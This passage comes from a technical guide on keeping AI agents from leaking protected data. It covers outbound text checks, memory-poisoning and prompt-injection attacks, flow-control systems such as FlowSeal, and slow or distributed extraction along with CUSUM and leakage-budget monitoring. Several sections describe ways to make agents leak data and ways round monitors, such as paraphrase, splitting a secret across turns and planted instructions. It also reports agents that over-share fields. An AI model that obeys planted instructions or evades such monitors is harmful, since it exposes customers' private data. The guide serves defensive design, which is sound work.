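Even if the outside address belongs to one of the 40 customers, the other 39 order numbers belong to other customers. The software can tell this from the register because each entry includes the owner.

The rule uses the address on file because anyone can write to the shop and claim to be a particular customer. If the agent can also edit customer records, text injected into an email could make it change the address before sending the reply. The shop should require confirmation from the old address before changing it, or at least refuse to send protected data to an address that changed in the same session.

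### Four ways of comparing

Looking up hashed values finds only exact matches. It works well for order numbers, account numbers and email addresses, which people normally copy unchanged. It fails if the text differs in any way that normalisation doesn't undo. For example, if the agent writes "four eight two" instead of "482", the hashes no longer match.

For longer text, such as a support ticket, the software can hash every run of, say, eight consecutive words and compare the hashes with those of outgoing messages. A 100-word passage has 93 such runs, and a message that copies 40 consecutive words from it contains 33 of them. Changing one word in the middle of the passage breaks eight runs, and a paraphrase that changes every eighth word, 12 words in all, leaves no run intact. Standard phrases cause false matches, so the software should ignore any run that appears in many unrelated tickets.

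Patterns find values by their form. A payment card number is a long string of digits, the last of which is a check on the others. Patterns can find card numbers and API tokens that never went into the register, including ones that a customer pasted into a ticket. But about one in ten random digit strings of the right length also passes the card check, and a pattern can't identify whose card number it has found. Names and delivery dates have no distinctive form.

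A language model can compare the meaning of a message with the protected records, so it may recognise a paraphrase, or a reply that confirms a fact without repeating it. But it needs the text of the records, not their hashes, so the software has to keep that text until the session ends or fetch it again. The model is also slower than a hash lookup, and it can misjudge a message or follow instructions planted in it.

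An operator can combine these methods according to how much computation they need. Exact matching and pattern matching can run on every message, fragment matching on long ones, and a language model only on messages to outside recipients from sessions that have read protected data.

### Measured error rates

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) compares how well several text detectors find leaked credentials, such as API keys, in a model's output. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen leak higher than a randomly chosen harmless output, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column uses the false-positive rates to estimate how many of 200 harmless replies, about one day's work for the shop's assistant, each detector would wrongly flag.

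| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Harmless replies held, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring match | 0.73 | 8% | 16 |
| Fuzzy match, which tolerates small differences | 0.80 | 11% | 22 |
| Semantic similarity, which compares meaning | 0.90 | 9% | 18 |
| LlamaGuard, a language model that classifies unsafe text | 0.85 | 18% | 36 |

Semantic similarity separated leaks from harmless text best, but it would still flag 18 harmless replies a day for an employee to check. Chauhan and Revankar also tested re-encoded and reworded credentials, and the text detectors did worse on several of these.

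The test used laboratory prompts and one small open model, Qwen-7B, so the rates may not carry over to a shop. Order numbers and surnames are also more likely to match by chance than credentials, which are long and random. The test didn't cover the arguments of tool calls, which Chauhan and Revankar call a "severe structural blind spot". An agent sends emails and web requests through tool calls, so an operator has to measure error rates on them separately.

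One detector looks at a model's internal activity before the model writes anything, so changing the wording doesn't hide a leak from it. It reached an AUROC of 0.998 with 1.5% false positives under controlled conditions. But it needs access to the model's internals, which companies using a commercial model over the internet generally don't have.

### Why flagging every send after a read fails

Text matching is imperfect, so a designer might ignore the text and flag any session that reads protected data and then sends something. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested such a rule against an attack that plants an instruction in an agent's long-term memory, for example to send reports to the attacker's address. The agent reads the instruction in a later session and obeys it.

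If the agent can get the attacker's address only by calling the memory tool, it has to read from memory before it can send anything to the attacker. Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks. At its measured operating point, the rule caught about 98% of attacks.

Legitimate work has the same order of steps, so the rule produces false alarms. In Leong's preregistered test, which covered 13 models and 4,160 runs, the rule flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. It flagged every session in which an agent read from memory before sending a harmless email.

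If 1% of the invented company's 5,000 daily sessions were attacks, the rule would catch 49 of the 50 attacks. It would also flag about 1,220 to 2,850 harmless sessions, so at most 3.85% of its alerts would be for attacks. The rule would do even worse at the shop, because the shop's support assistant looks up an order before almost every reply.

In Leong's test, a check based only on details of the recipient flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. A combination of that check and the read-then-send rule still flagged 58 of them. An earlier version of the paper had recommended using the rule as a first filter before a recipient check, but Leong withdrew that recommendation after these results.

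The shop's rule for order numbers needs more information than either of these checks. It compares the owner of each value with the recipient, so a normal reply to an outside customer passes. The rule works only if the register is complete. Leong didn't test such a rule.

Another of Leong's experiments shows how a register can miss reads. Some agent frameworks search the agent's memory and add the results to the model's context without a tool call. The log showed the read in all 80 successful attacks where GPT-4.1 fetched the planted text with a tool, but in none of the 141 where the framework supplied it. The code that adds data to the context should therefore update the register, whether or not the model asked for the data. Standard monitoring software can already record these framework searches as separate events.

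### Labels that follow the data

Rewording a message doesn't defeat sensitivity labels, because they depend on what the session has read rather than on the text it sends. Once a session has read payroll data, the email tool accepts only recipients who are allowed to receive such data. *Silent Egress* (2026) also distinguishes tracking data by its source from filtering outgoing text.

Later papers often compare their designs with CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025. Eisenach and colleagues say that both label data and check how it flows between an agent's tool calls.

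Labels work well for the shop's simplest job. If a session reads only one customer's row and can email only the address on file for her, the software doesn't have to inspect the text, because the reply can't give her anyone else's data however the model words it.

If the assistant searches by surname and gets ten matches, the session carries labels for ten customers. No single recipient may receive data about all ten, so the software would block even a reply that said only "We are closed on Monday." One solution is to run the search in a separate session that returns only the chosen customer's number, then write the reply in a new session. Another is to make an exception for messages that contain no protected data, but then the software has to inspect the text after all.

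Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built a system called FlowSeal that takes the second approach. The operator first registers the sensitive records, with their owners and permitted recipients. FlowSeal's software runs between the agent and its tools. It scans each tool result for registered records, keeps a list of those the agent has seen, and checks every attempt to write or share. It allows a message if:

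label(message) ≤ label(destination), or a separate check returns SAFE

In this scheme, a message takes the highest sensitivity label of any data that went into it, and a destination's label sets the most sensitive data it may receive. A summary of two records can therefore go only to a destination allowed to receive both. The system allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to banned ones. For all other recipients, a separate language model receives only the protected records and the proposed message, and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. Ordinary software triggers this check, so the agent can't skip it.

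Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with defences that rely on instructions to the agent, including one that told the agent to verify who was asking and get the data owner's consent. The attackers made ordinary requests, without prompt injection, in 105 scenarios run three times each.

| How the attacker framed the request | Sensitive items leaked with instructions to get consent | Sensitive items leaked with FlowSeal |
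|---|---|---|
| Fill in part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the false entries from a list about someone | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Ask in one channel for data to appear in another | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The second attack works even though the agent writes nothing sensitive. The agent deletes the false entries from a list, so the attacker learns that the remaining ones are true. Checking the agent's output for exact matches would find nothing, but FlowSeal's checker can compare the proposed deletions with the records.

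Shim and colleagues also switched off parts of FlowSeal to see which ones mattered, using the shared-page attack:

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No software between the agent and its tools | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |

When the checker always answered BLOCKED, FlowSeal relied on labels alone, and the agent couldn't complete any task. This is an extreme case, because every recipient was unknown and the data owners ignored all requests for permission. Even so, FlowSeal's low leak rate clearly depends on a language model's judgement as well as on fixed rules. The paper's formal guarantee also depends on that judgement, since it holds only if the checker never wrongly answers SAFE. Paraphrases were the main kind of leak the checker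 missed.

The complete system finished 72.4% of the harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best instruction-based defence, but these tasks didn't involve requests for sensitive information. FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the sensitive records that were legitimately requested and that the owner would have agreed to share, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four of the other defences, mainly because the agent asked the owner for permission less often. This would be a serious weakness for the shop, because most of its replies contain the customer's own data. Fixed rules that approve common cases in advance, such as sending customers their own order numbers, would reduce the need to ask.

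FlowSeal increased the cost of a run from $0.092 to $0.109 and the running time by 37%. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate from the list-deletion attack was 34.7% under another defence and zero under FlowSeal. Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of the study, so the leak rates don't show how FlowSeal would perform against an agent following planted instructions.

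### Sending more than the task needs

A message can go to the right person and still contain too much. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, describe a user who asks an agent to send the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The agent reads the transaction file and also sends the card number and its security code. They define over-shared data as:

over-shared = (sent − (needed ∪ asked for)) ∩ read

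Over-shared data is anything the agent read and sent that the recipient's task didn't need and the user didn't ask it to send. Suppose the shop's assistant reads a customer's row and replies with her name, parcel number, address and telephone number. If the reply needs only the name and parcel number, the address and telephone number are over-shared. A rule based only on ownership would let them through because all four fields belong to the customer, but sending the extra two would still cause harm if someone else could read her mailbox.

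Lin and colleagues built a test environment from 6,675 real agent tools. Their software looked for chains of tools in which one reads data and another sends it, and wrote user requests that would trigger each chain. It found over-sharing in 57.07% of the chains, and 65.42% of the fields sent were unnecessary. A panel of language models decided which fields were necessary, so these figures depend on its judgement. The figures also describe possible chains rather than ordinary sessions, in which people may use some chains far more than others.

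The tools are partly the cause, because a tool that reads a whole file gives the agent every field in it, and the model then has to leave out whatever the recipient doesn't need. The operator can have the tool return fewer fields, which also reduces what the read meter counts. For common tasks, the outbound check can use a list of permitted fields. A reply about a late parcel could contain the customer's name, the order number and the delivery date, and the software would remove any other register data from the draft or return the draft to the agent.

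### Separating the reader from the sender

The outbound check has to find protected data in free text because the same agent reads the data and writes the message. An operator can avoid having to search free text by giving the two jobs to separate agents and limiting what passes between them, for example with L3M's fixed-length messages. Eisenach and colleagues also describe a stricter design, not yet part of the working system, in which the agent with private data can only choose from a list of options.

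A choice among N options can carry at most log₂ N bits of information, because N possible answers are all the other side can ever see. This holds however much data the agent read before choosing. The table compares some possible messages:

| What passes from the reader to the sender | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| A 300-byte free-text reply | 2,400 bits |
| One of 256 options | 8 bits |
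| One of 8 options | 3 bits |

A ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, and one choice among eight carries at most three, which is too few to reveal it. Repeated choices can reveal more, so a leakage budget has to count them together.

For the shop, the options could be eight standard replies, such as "Your parcel is delayed and should arrive on [date]." The assistant reads the order and chooses a reply. Ordinary software then fills in the date from that customer's own row and sends the message to her address on file. The model writes none of the message, so it can't hide data in the text.

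The bound holds only if the options contain no private data, software chooses the recipient, and the timing and number of messages reveal nothing. If the reading agent writes the options itself, Eisenach and colleagues count their text as ordinary bytes. If the agent could choose freely among 40,000 customers, its choice of recipient would carry another 15 bits. Even when the bound holds, a single bit can be sensitive.

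Eisenach and colleagues apply the same idea to incoming text, to keep planted instructions away from the agent that has the data. A separate model with no private data and no network access reads an untrusted page, and software reduces its answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear". A malicious page can therefore pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits per question to the main agent. CaMeL similarly separates a quarantined model from a privileged one. The shop could have a quarantined model sort incoming email into "late parcel", "return" or "other", while ordinary software picks out the order number by its pattern. The assistant with database access would then never read the customer's text. A planted instruction could still put an email in the wrong category, and an employee would have to handle questions that don't fit any standard reply.

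## Slow extraction

Slow extraction means copying data over a long time in amounts small enough to pass outbound checks and stay under read limits. This can work because outbound checks usually examine one message at a time, and most read limits cover one session or one day.

### Waiting for the reset

A daily limit starts again from zero every day. If L is the limit and n is the number of days that have passed, the bound on what one principal can read is:

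total read ≤ n × L

The operator chooses L, but n keeps growing, so a daily limit only delays a patient thief.

A longer period doesn't solve this. Suppose the invented company adds a yearly limit. The average employee's agent reads 500 records a day, or 125,000 over 250 working days, so a limit 20% above that would be 150,000. A thief could then take 100 extra records every working day without exceeding the limit, or 25,000 over the year.

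The theft leaves a trace because it raises the account's average from 500 records a day to 600. If the employee's own reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 records, an extra 100 is hard to see on any single day. But the number of stolen records grows in proportion to the number of days, while random variation in the total grows only with the square root of that number. After four days, the thief has taken 400 records, which equals the normal variation in a four-day total (200 × √4 = 400). After 36 days, the thief has taken 3,600 records, three times the normal variation of 1,200.

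### The cumulative-sum test

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, uses this difference. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and factories use it to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Its main use is detecting gradual shifts, according to *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013).

Each day, the software takes the number of records read and subtracts the normal average and a small allowance. It adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the formula:

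new total = max(0, old total + x − μ − k)

Here x is the day's reading, μ is the normal average and k is the allowance. The software raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold h. In this example, k is 0.25 standard deviations, or 50 records, and h is 8 standard deviations, or 1,600 records. The software therefore subtracts 550 from each day's reading:

| Day | Records read | Reading minus 550 | Running total |
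|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 480 | −70 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 720 | +170 | 170 |
| Wednesday | 610 | +60 | 230 |
| Thursday | 390 | −160 | 70 |
| Friday | 850 | +300 | 370 |

The total rises when a reading is above a certain level. In honest use, the average reading is 50 below that level, so the total keeps falling back towards zero. During the theft, the average is 50 above it, so the total tends to climb.

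The allowance comes from comparing two explanations of each day's reading, theft and no theft. If the reading is z standard deviations above normal, and a theft would raise the average by δ standard deviations, the logarithm of how much better theft explains the reading is:

δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

A day therefore counts as evidence of theft only if z exceeds δ/2. The thief in this example raises the average by half a standard deviation, so the right allowance is 0.25. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the same rule and notes that a test with this allowance detects the chosen shift sooner, on average, than any other test with the same false alarm rate.

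### How long the alarm takes

Statisticians compare such tests by their average run length, which SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines as the expected number of samples before the test signals a problem. The average run length should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a shift.

The simplest alternative is an alarm on any single day more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means more than 1,100 records. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, an alarm for readings more than three standard deviations from normal in either direction gives a false alarm about once in 370 observations. An alarm for high readings alone does so about once in 740. The cumulative-sum test with the settings above has almost the same rate, so the comparison is fair. Across 250 principals, either test raises a false alarm about every three days.

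| Extra records taken per day | One-day alarm: average days to fire | Records lost | Cumulative sum: average days to fire | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 336 | 16,800 | 84 | 4,200 |
| 100 | 161 | 16,100 | 29 | 2,900 |
| 200 | 44 | 8,800 | 11.3 | 2,300 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 2,500 | 5.1 | 2,000 |

If a thief takes 100 records a day, the one-day alarm fires only when the employee's own reading that day is at least 500 above normal. This happens on about one day in 161. Because each day is an independent chance, one such theft in ten would continue for more than a year before the alarm fired. The cumulative sum rises by an average of 50 a day. At that rate it would reach 1,600 in 32 days, but the average time is slightly shorter, at 29 days, because the sum can't fall below zero on quiet days.

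The cumulative-sum alarm also helps the investigator estimate when the theft began. The last day the total was zero gives a rough start date, whereas a one-day alarm shows only a single busy day.

For fast copying, the one-day alarm is just as good, and a hard limit is better than either alarm because it stops the read. A company can run both alarms if its staff can review up to two false alarms every three days.

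The settings have to match the theft the company wants to catch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* lists half a standard deviation as a common allowance and four standard deviations as a common threshold. With those values, the test would take about 27 days to detect the theft of 100 records a day, only two days less. It would also raise more than twice as many false alarms, about three every four days across the company.

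These figures depend on daily reading following a bell curve and on each day being independent of the last, but real reading is less regular. If an employee covers for a colleague and reads 1,000 records a day, the total rises by 450 a day and passes 1,600 on the fourth day. The reviewer needs to see work assignments and holiday records to recognise the cause quickly.

The average must also stay fixed while the test runs. If the software recalculates it from the previous 30 days, the stolen records gradually raise it. The extra 100 a day would then add only about 400 to the total before the average rose to match, far short of 1,600. A person should therefore approve any increase in a principal's average.

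### Why chosen records remain exposed

A thief who copies slowly enough to escape notice can't take the bulk of a large table. At 100 records a day, copying all 2,000,000 would take about 55 years, even if the thief worked every day and no alarm fired. Long before then, the employee would have left and many of the addresses would be out of date.

But a thief may want only one password, which takes a single read, or the records of the 700 most valuable customers, which take a week to read at the same pace. Over that week, the one-day alarm has about a 4% chance of firing, and the theft adds only about 350 to the cumulative sum.

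The company can reduce this exposure by keeping a separate cumulative sum for its most sensitive records. Suppose an employee normally reads 10 valuable customers' records a day, with a standard deviation of 5. An extra 100 would trigger the alarm on the first day. A thief who took only 2.5 extra a day, raising the average by half a standard deviation, would have about 72 of the 700 when the alarm fired. This works only if the company has labelled those customers in advance.

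### A secret sent in pieces

Checks on outgoing data have the same weakness. A check that looks for whole values, such as a 40-character key, misses a message that contains only two of the characters. Searching for every two-character piece would flag almost every legitimate message, because such short pieces often appear by chance. A language model that judges each message separately can also miss the leak, since each message may look harmless on its own.

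Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) describes a flaw that let data leave ChatGPT in very small pieces. OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December 2025.

To catch slow extraction, the software has to track what earlier messages revealed. It can do so with a leakage budget, which limits the total information about protected data that may leave over many messages.

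A budget can't replace the check on each message, because many leaks happen early. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured what groups of agents disclosed over 20 turns. Cumulative disclosure rose from 0.020 at the first turn to 0.321 at the twentieth, but 188 of the 311 first disclosures came in turns 1 to 3, and only 69 came after turn 10. Requests for confirmation led to disclosure 25.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other types of turn. The paper found no evidence of steady accumulation. But the other turns it describes, such as handoffs and requests to elaborate, resemble ordinary cooperation, so the results don't show what would happen if a thief deliberately split a secret across many turns.

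### NIMBUS: an estimate of what a conversation has leaked

Chauhan and Revankar built a monitor called NIMBUS for this kind of leak. After each reply, a trained model compares it with the real secret and 16 false ones, and estimates the probability p that the reply goes with the real one. The score, in bits, is:

score = log₂(17p)

If the reply reveals nothing about the secret, all 17 candidates look equally likely, so p is 1/17 and the score is zero. If the reply points clearly to the real secret, p is close to 1 and the score is about 4.1 bits. NIMBUS adds up the scores over the conversation. It removes suspicious text when the total reaches 90% of the budget and blocks the reply when it reaches 100%.

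The test used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, four to eight of the turns were attempts to leak a small part of a credential.

| Check | Attacks detected | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Substring match | 0% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard, on each turn separately | 12% | 4% |
| Planted fake credentials | 6% | 0% |
| NIMBUS with a 10-bit budget | 90% | 0% |

NIMBUS typically detected an attack at turn 9, and LlamaGuard at turn 18. The difference is large enough to show that adding up small leaks helps, but the sample is small, with 45 attacks detected in 50 conversations. By a standard calculation, the true detection rate for conversations like these could be from about 79% to 96%. Chauhan and Revankar wrote the conversations themselves and call the result preliminary. Every conversation contained an attack, so the test doesn't show whether the score would gradually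 reach the budget in a long conversation without one.

The score estimates a lower bound on the information leaked, so the real leak can be larger than the score. Even a leak of exactly 10 bits would be too much for some secrets, because it would reduce the possibilities for a six-digit code from a million to about a thousand.

Because one turn can score at most 4.1 bits, NIMBUS can't detect a whole credential leaking at once, and another check has to do that. It also missed conversations that leaked data early and ended before the total reached the budget. The total resets with each new conversation unless the operator stores it.

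### PlanTwin: a budget for each file

*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the budget to the data instead of the conversation. In this system, a cloud model plans work on private files without seeing them. Software on the user's machine sends the model short descriptions, for example that a file is code, handles logins and depends on another file. The model requests operations on the files, and the local software carries them out.

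Each detail in a description has a score based on how much it helps to identify the file. The type of file scores 0.5, its role scores 2 and a link to another file scores 3. The local software adds up the scores of the details it has disclosed about each file and refuses any disclosure that would take the total past that file's limit. Repeating a detail does not add to the total. Yu and colleagues set the scores by judgement and do not claim that the scores measure information exactly.

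An experiment shows why the details have to be added up. Yu and colleagues simulated an adversary who tried to match a description to the correct file among 15 candidates:

| What the adversary knew | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 6.6% |
| Type of file | 33.5% |
| Type and role | 78.6% |
| All disclosed details used in the test | 94.1% |

The budget also affects the quality of the work. The main measure is a plan-quality score, which is 1 when the model requests exactly the operations the task needs. The score fell from 0.801 to 0.513 when budgets were cut to a quarter of their normal size. It stayed at 0.801 at three-quarters, so the normal budgets had some room to spare on individual tasks.

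Yu and colleagues then ran 58 tasks in a row without resetting the budgets. The average score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, because higher scores on document and security tasks offset most of the losses on other tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute these gains to useful descriptions left over from earlier tasks. Scores fell from 0.753 to 0.520 on coding tasks and from 1.000 to 0.833 on data-processing tasks, because these tasks returned to the same files and used up their budgets.

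By the end of the run, the budgets for all ten types of work had run out, and the software had blocked eight files completely. The descriptions don't contain raw secrets, so none left the machine, with or without the reset, and the budget protected only the identity of the files. An employee at the invented company starts 20 sessions a day, so a run of 58 tasks represents less than three days' work.

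### A ledger with a proven bound

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a budget with a mathematical guarantee. A small model on the user's machine reads a private document, while a larger cloud model sees only what the user has agreed to share, such as the question. The two models write the answer together. For each word or part of a word, a ledger on the user's machine adds up how far the private document has moved the answer from what the cloud model's own replies would have produced. Once the total reaches the budget, the document stops influencing the answer.

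The ledger measures information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Yuan and colleagues prove that, on average, the cloud provider learns no more about the document than the budget allows, whatever the cloud model sends back. The proof covers the content of messages but not their timing.

They tested a budget of 16 nats per answer on questions about private documents and on maths problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud model. Answers to the document questions were scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer.

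| Setting | Document questions | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone | 0.097 | 1.2% |
| Small local model alone | 0.150 | 10.6% |
| Both, with a 16-nat budget | 0.157 | 1.2% |
| Both, with no limit | 0.158 | 76.9% |
| Cloud model given everything | 0.354 | 87.0% |

On this set of document questions, the 16-nat budget kept nearly all the improvement over the cloud model alone, but the improvement was small, and the local model did almost as well without disclosing anything. On the maths problems, the same budget removed the improvement completely, because an unrestricted answer used 72 nats on average. A 64-nat budget restored about two-thirds of it.

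A budget of 16 nats is still too large to protect a short secret. A random six-digit code contains only about 13.8 nats, so the budget allows all of it to leak. With a budget of 4 nats, the guarantee limits the chance of guessing the code to 34%. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 would require a budget of 0.006 nats, which would let the answer use almost nothing from the document.

In a test of 48 questions that asked for such a code, 46 answers revealed it with no limit, and none did with a limit of 4 or 16 nats. The proof no longer rules out a leak at 16 nats, so the result there is only an observation.

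The budgets also add up, so four answers at 4 nats each can release 16 nats, enough for the whole code. A per-answer budget therefore has the same weakness as a daily read limit, and Yuan and colleagues recommend keeping one ledger for each document. But with a total of 16 nats for a document, the private text could stop influencing answers after the fourth question.

### The refill dilemma

A budget has to refill, or honest work eventually uses it up, but each refill also gives a thief a new allowance. Suppose the invented company gives each principal a budget of 10,000 records that never refills, because that is the largest loss it will accept. An employee who reads 500 new records a day would use this up in 20 working days. To let the employee continue, the budget must refill by at least 500 records a day, and a thief who takes over the account can then take 500 a day until someone notices.

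Any refill rate that allows honest work also allows slow theft, because honest and stolen reads count the same against the budget. Counting distinct records reduces this problem if the read meter keeps its list of records already read from one day to the next. An account manager who looks after the same 800 customers could then work indefinitely with a permanent budget of 1,000 customers. A thief using the manager's account could never get more than 1,000 customers' records. This doesn't help support staff, who deal with different customers every day.

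For support staff, the read budget can be refilled after a review instead of on a schedule. When the budget runs out, the data owner compares the records read with the customers named in that period's support tickets, and refills the budget only if they match. A thief who has taken 100 extra records a day for two weeks would have about 1,000 reads with no matching ticket. The comparison requires the software to log which ticket each session was for.

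The size of the budget then determines how many reviews the company has to do. With 250 principals and a budget of 10,000 records each, it would have to do about 12 every working day. A budget of 20,000 would halve the number of reviews but double the number of records a thief could take before anyone checked.

Small secrets need different treatment, because even a tiny refill of the agent's budget is enough to read a whole password. The company can set the agent's budget for passwords and keys to zero and keep them in the tool server, as with the database password.

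## Extraction spread over many sessions, accounts or agents

A read limit restricts only the session or account whose reads it counts. Distributed extraction means copying data through many sessions, accounts or agents, each of which stays under its own limit. At the invented company, one principal limited to 900 records per session can take 18,000 records a day by running 20 sessions. Fifty principals doing the same can take 900,000 records a day and copy the whole table of 2,000,000 in just over two days.

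The daily limit of 2,000 records per principal slows this down but has the same weakness:

| Principals the thief uses | Time to copy the table under the session limit alone | Time with the daily limit as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 days | 1,000 days |
| 50 | 2.2 days | 20 days |
| 250 | Less than half a day | 4 days |

These times assume that the principals do no other work and never read the same record twice. An attacker can reach fifty employees' agents without stealing fifty passwords, by planting instructions in a shared document that all the agents read.

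### Adding up everyone's reading

The company can also keep one pooled count for all 250 principals, who normally read 125,000 records a day between them. Suppose it sets an alarm at a daily total of 250,000. Fifty principals taking 18,000 each would push the total to 1,000,000, so the alarm would fire about two hours into an eight-hour day. A thief who stayed under the alarm could take at most 125,000 records a day on top of normal reading, and would need at least 16 days to copy the table.

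A thief can still take about 225,000 records in two hours. An hourly alarm set at twice the normal hourly total would go off after 15 minutes, when the thief had about 28,000. The threshold should also be lower at weekends. If employees read almost nothing on those days, an alarm fixed at 250,000 would let a thief take nearly that many records and finish copying the table in less than two weeks.

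An alarm at twice the normal total misses smaller thefts. If fifty accounts each read exactly their daily limit of 2,000 records and the others read as usual, the total is 200,000. The company can set a lower threshold because random differences between employees partly cancel out. If each employee's daily reading has a standard deviation of 200 records and doesn't depend on anyone else's, the total has a standard deviation of 200 × √250, or about 3,160. An alarm three standard deviations above normal would fire at about 134,500.

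The pooled alarm can detect a theft that barely affects any one account. Suppose a thief takes 50 extra records a day through each of the 250 accounts, or 12,500 a day in total. A cumulative-sum test on one account would take an average of 84 days to fire. The pooled alarm has about an 83% chance of firing on the first day.

### What pooling costs

In practice, employees' reading tends to rise and fall together because they have busy days at the same time. If a billing error makes everyone read 10% more, the total rises by 12,500, the same increase as in the theft. If busy days give the total a standard deviation of 12,500, an alarm three standard deviations above normal has to be set at 162,500. A thief could then take up to 37,500 records on an average day and finish in about 53 days. Dividing the total by the number of customer enquiries helps, because a busy day raises both figures while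 a theft raises only the total.

A pooled hard limit also lets one user block everyone else. Without a daily limit for each principal, a single faulty agent could use up the spare 125,000 records in 139 sessions of 900. An attacker could do the same on purpose to stop the company working. The pooled count should therefore raise an alarm instead of stopping all reading. The software could then temporarily ask for confirmation from anyone who reads more than 1,000 records in a day. If reading follows a bell curve, this would affect about two honest employees a day.

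The alarm doesn't identify who is taking the data. Fifty accounts that jump from 500 records a day to 18,000 are easy to find, but it is harder to find 250 accounts that each read 50 extra records a day. In that case, the investigator has to look for something the extra reads have in common, such as a document that all the agents had opened or a lack of matching support tickets. The company still needs baselines for each principal, even though detectors find fewer attacks as the number of accounts grows.

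Servers that enforce the same pooled limit also have to agree on how many records agents have read. Suppose four servers share an allowance of 250,000 records and lose contact with one another. If each continues to allow the full amount, agents can read 1,000,000. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show that disconnected parts of a system can't all keep drawing on a shared allowance safely. The operator has to divide it beforehand, for example into 62,500 records per server. A busy server may then use up its share while another has some left.

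### What to group the counts by

A daily limit for each person covers more than one for each principal, because one employee may have an ordinary account, an administrator account and three agents. All five should share one allowance. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) group activity by user ID to detect other kinds of misuse, but they assume that the attacker doesn't spread activity across accounts.

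Adding up numbers across sessions is easier than combining suspicious content. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested a language model on 26 simulated attacks, each spread over many sessions. Judging each session separately, the model found all 26 attacks, but only 14 after another model had reworded the suspicious sessions to look harmless. It found 13 of the reworded attacks when given the full log, and 19 when given a selection of up to 50 important messages. The selection also produced the fewest false alarms, three in 28 harmless cases, compared with seven for the full log and 12 for separate sessions. The test was small and used one family of models.

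Counting reads by data source includes every account that reads a table, but it misses copies held elsewhere. If a company gives its customer table to a call centre and a marketing agency, a thief can take a different third of the records from each of the three organisations. None of their counters would show more than a third of the table. They would have to share their counts or alerts to see the whole theft.

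Organisations or agents can also hold different facts about the same people. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes tests in which one agent might know the name linked to an ID number and another might know the product linked to it. An agent that questions both can work out who has the product, although neither answer reveals it alone, and a count of records doesn't measure what the combined answers reveal.

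Another option is to track the share of the table that all accounts together read each month. This needs one bit per record, or 250 kilobytes for the invented company. Suppose employees normally read the records of the 200,000 customers who make contact each month, which is 10% of the table. An alarm at 15% would fire after a thief had read 100,000 other records, however many accounts the thief used. A thief who stayed below the alarm every month would need at least 18 months to copy the rest of the table.

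Tracking the share of the table that has been read works only if ordinary reading stays within a small part of it. If employees read records at random, 125,000 reads a day would cover about 71% of the table in 20 working days, so the alarm threshold would have to be higher than that. Backup jobs read the whole table, so they need a separate count. Tracking the share also doesn't protect the 700 most valuable customers, because they make up only 0.035% of the table.

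The company can also count by destination, because fifty accounts may send data to the same place. If each of the fifty sends 40 messages to one outside address, with one customer's details in each message, the messages may look routine, but the address has received details of 2,000 customers. Zhu and Wang include disclosures to a particular recipient among the things a budget can count. Counting by destination fails if the thief uses many addresses, or a file-sharing site that employees also use for legitimate work. It also misses data that a dishonest employee copies from the screen.

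### A case with 24,000 accounts

Grouping by person fails when one person can easily create many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The target was model output rather than stored records. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

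That averages about 670 exchanges per account. If someone used 24,000 accounts to copy the invented company's table, each account would need to read only 84 records, less than a tenth of the session limit of 900. For the shop's table of 40,000 customers, two records per account would be enough.

Banning individual accounts had little effect, because new ones replaced them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns through links between accounts, including network addresses and request metadata. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used several types of account. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but the campaign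 produced more than 13 million exchanges.

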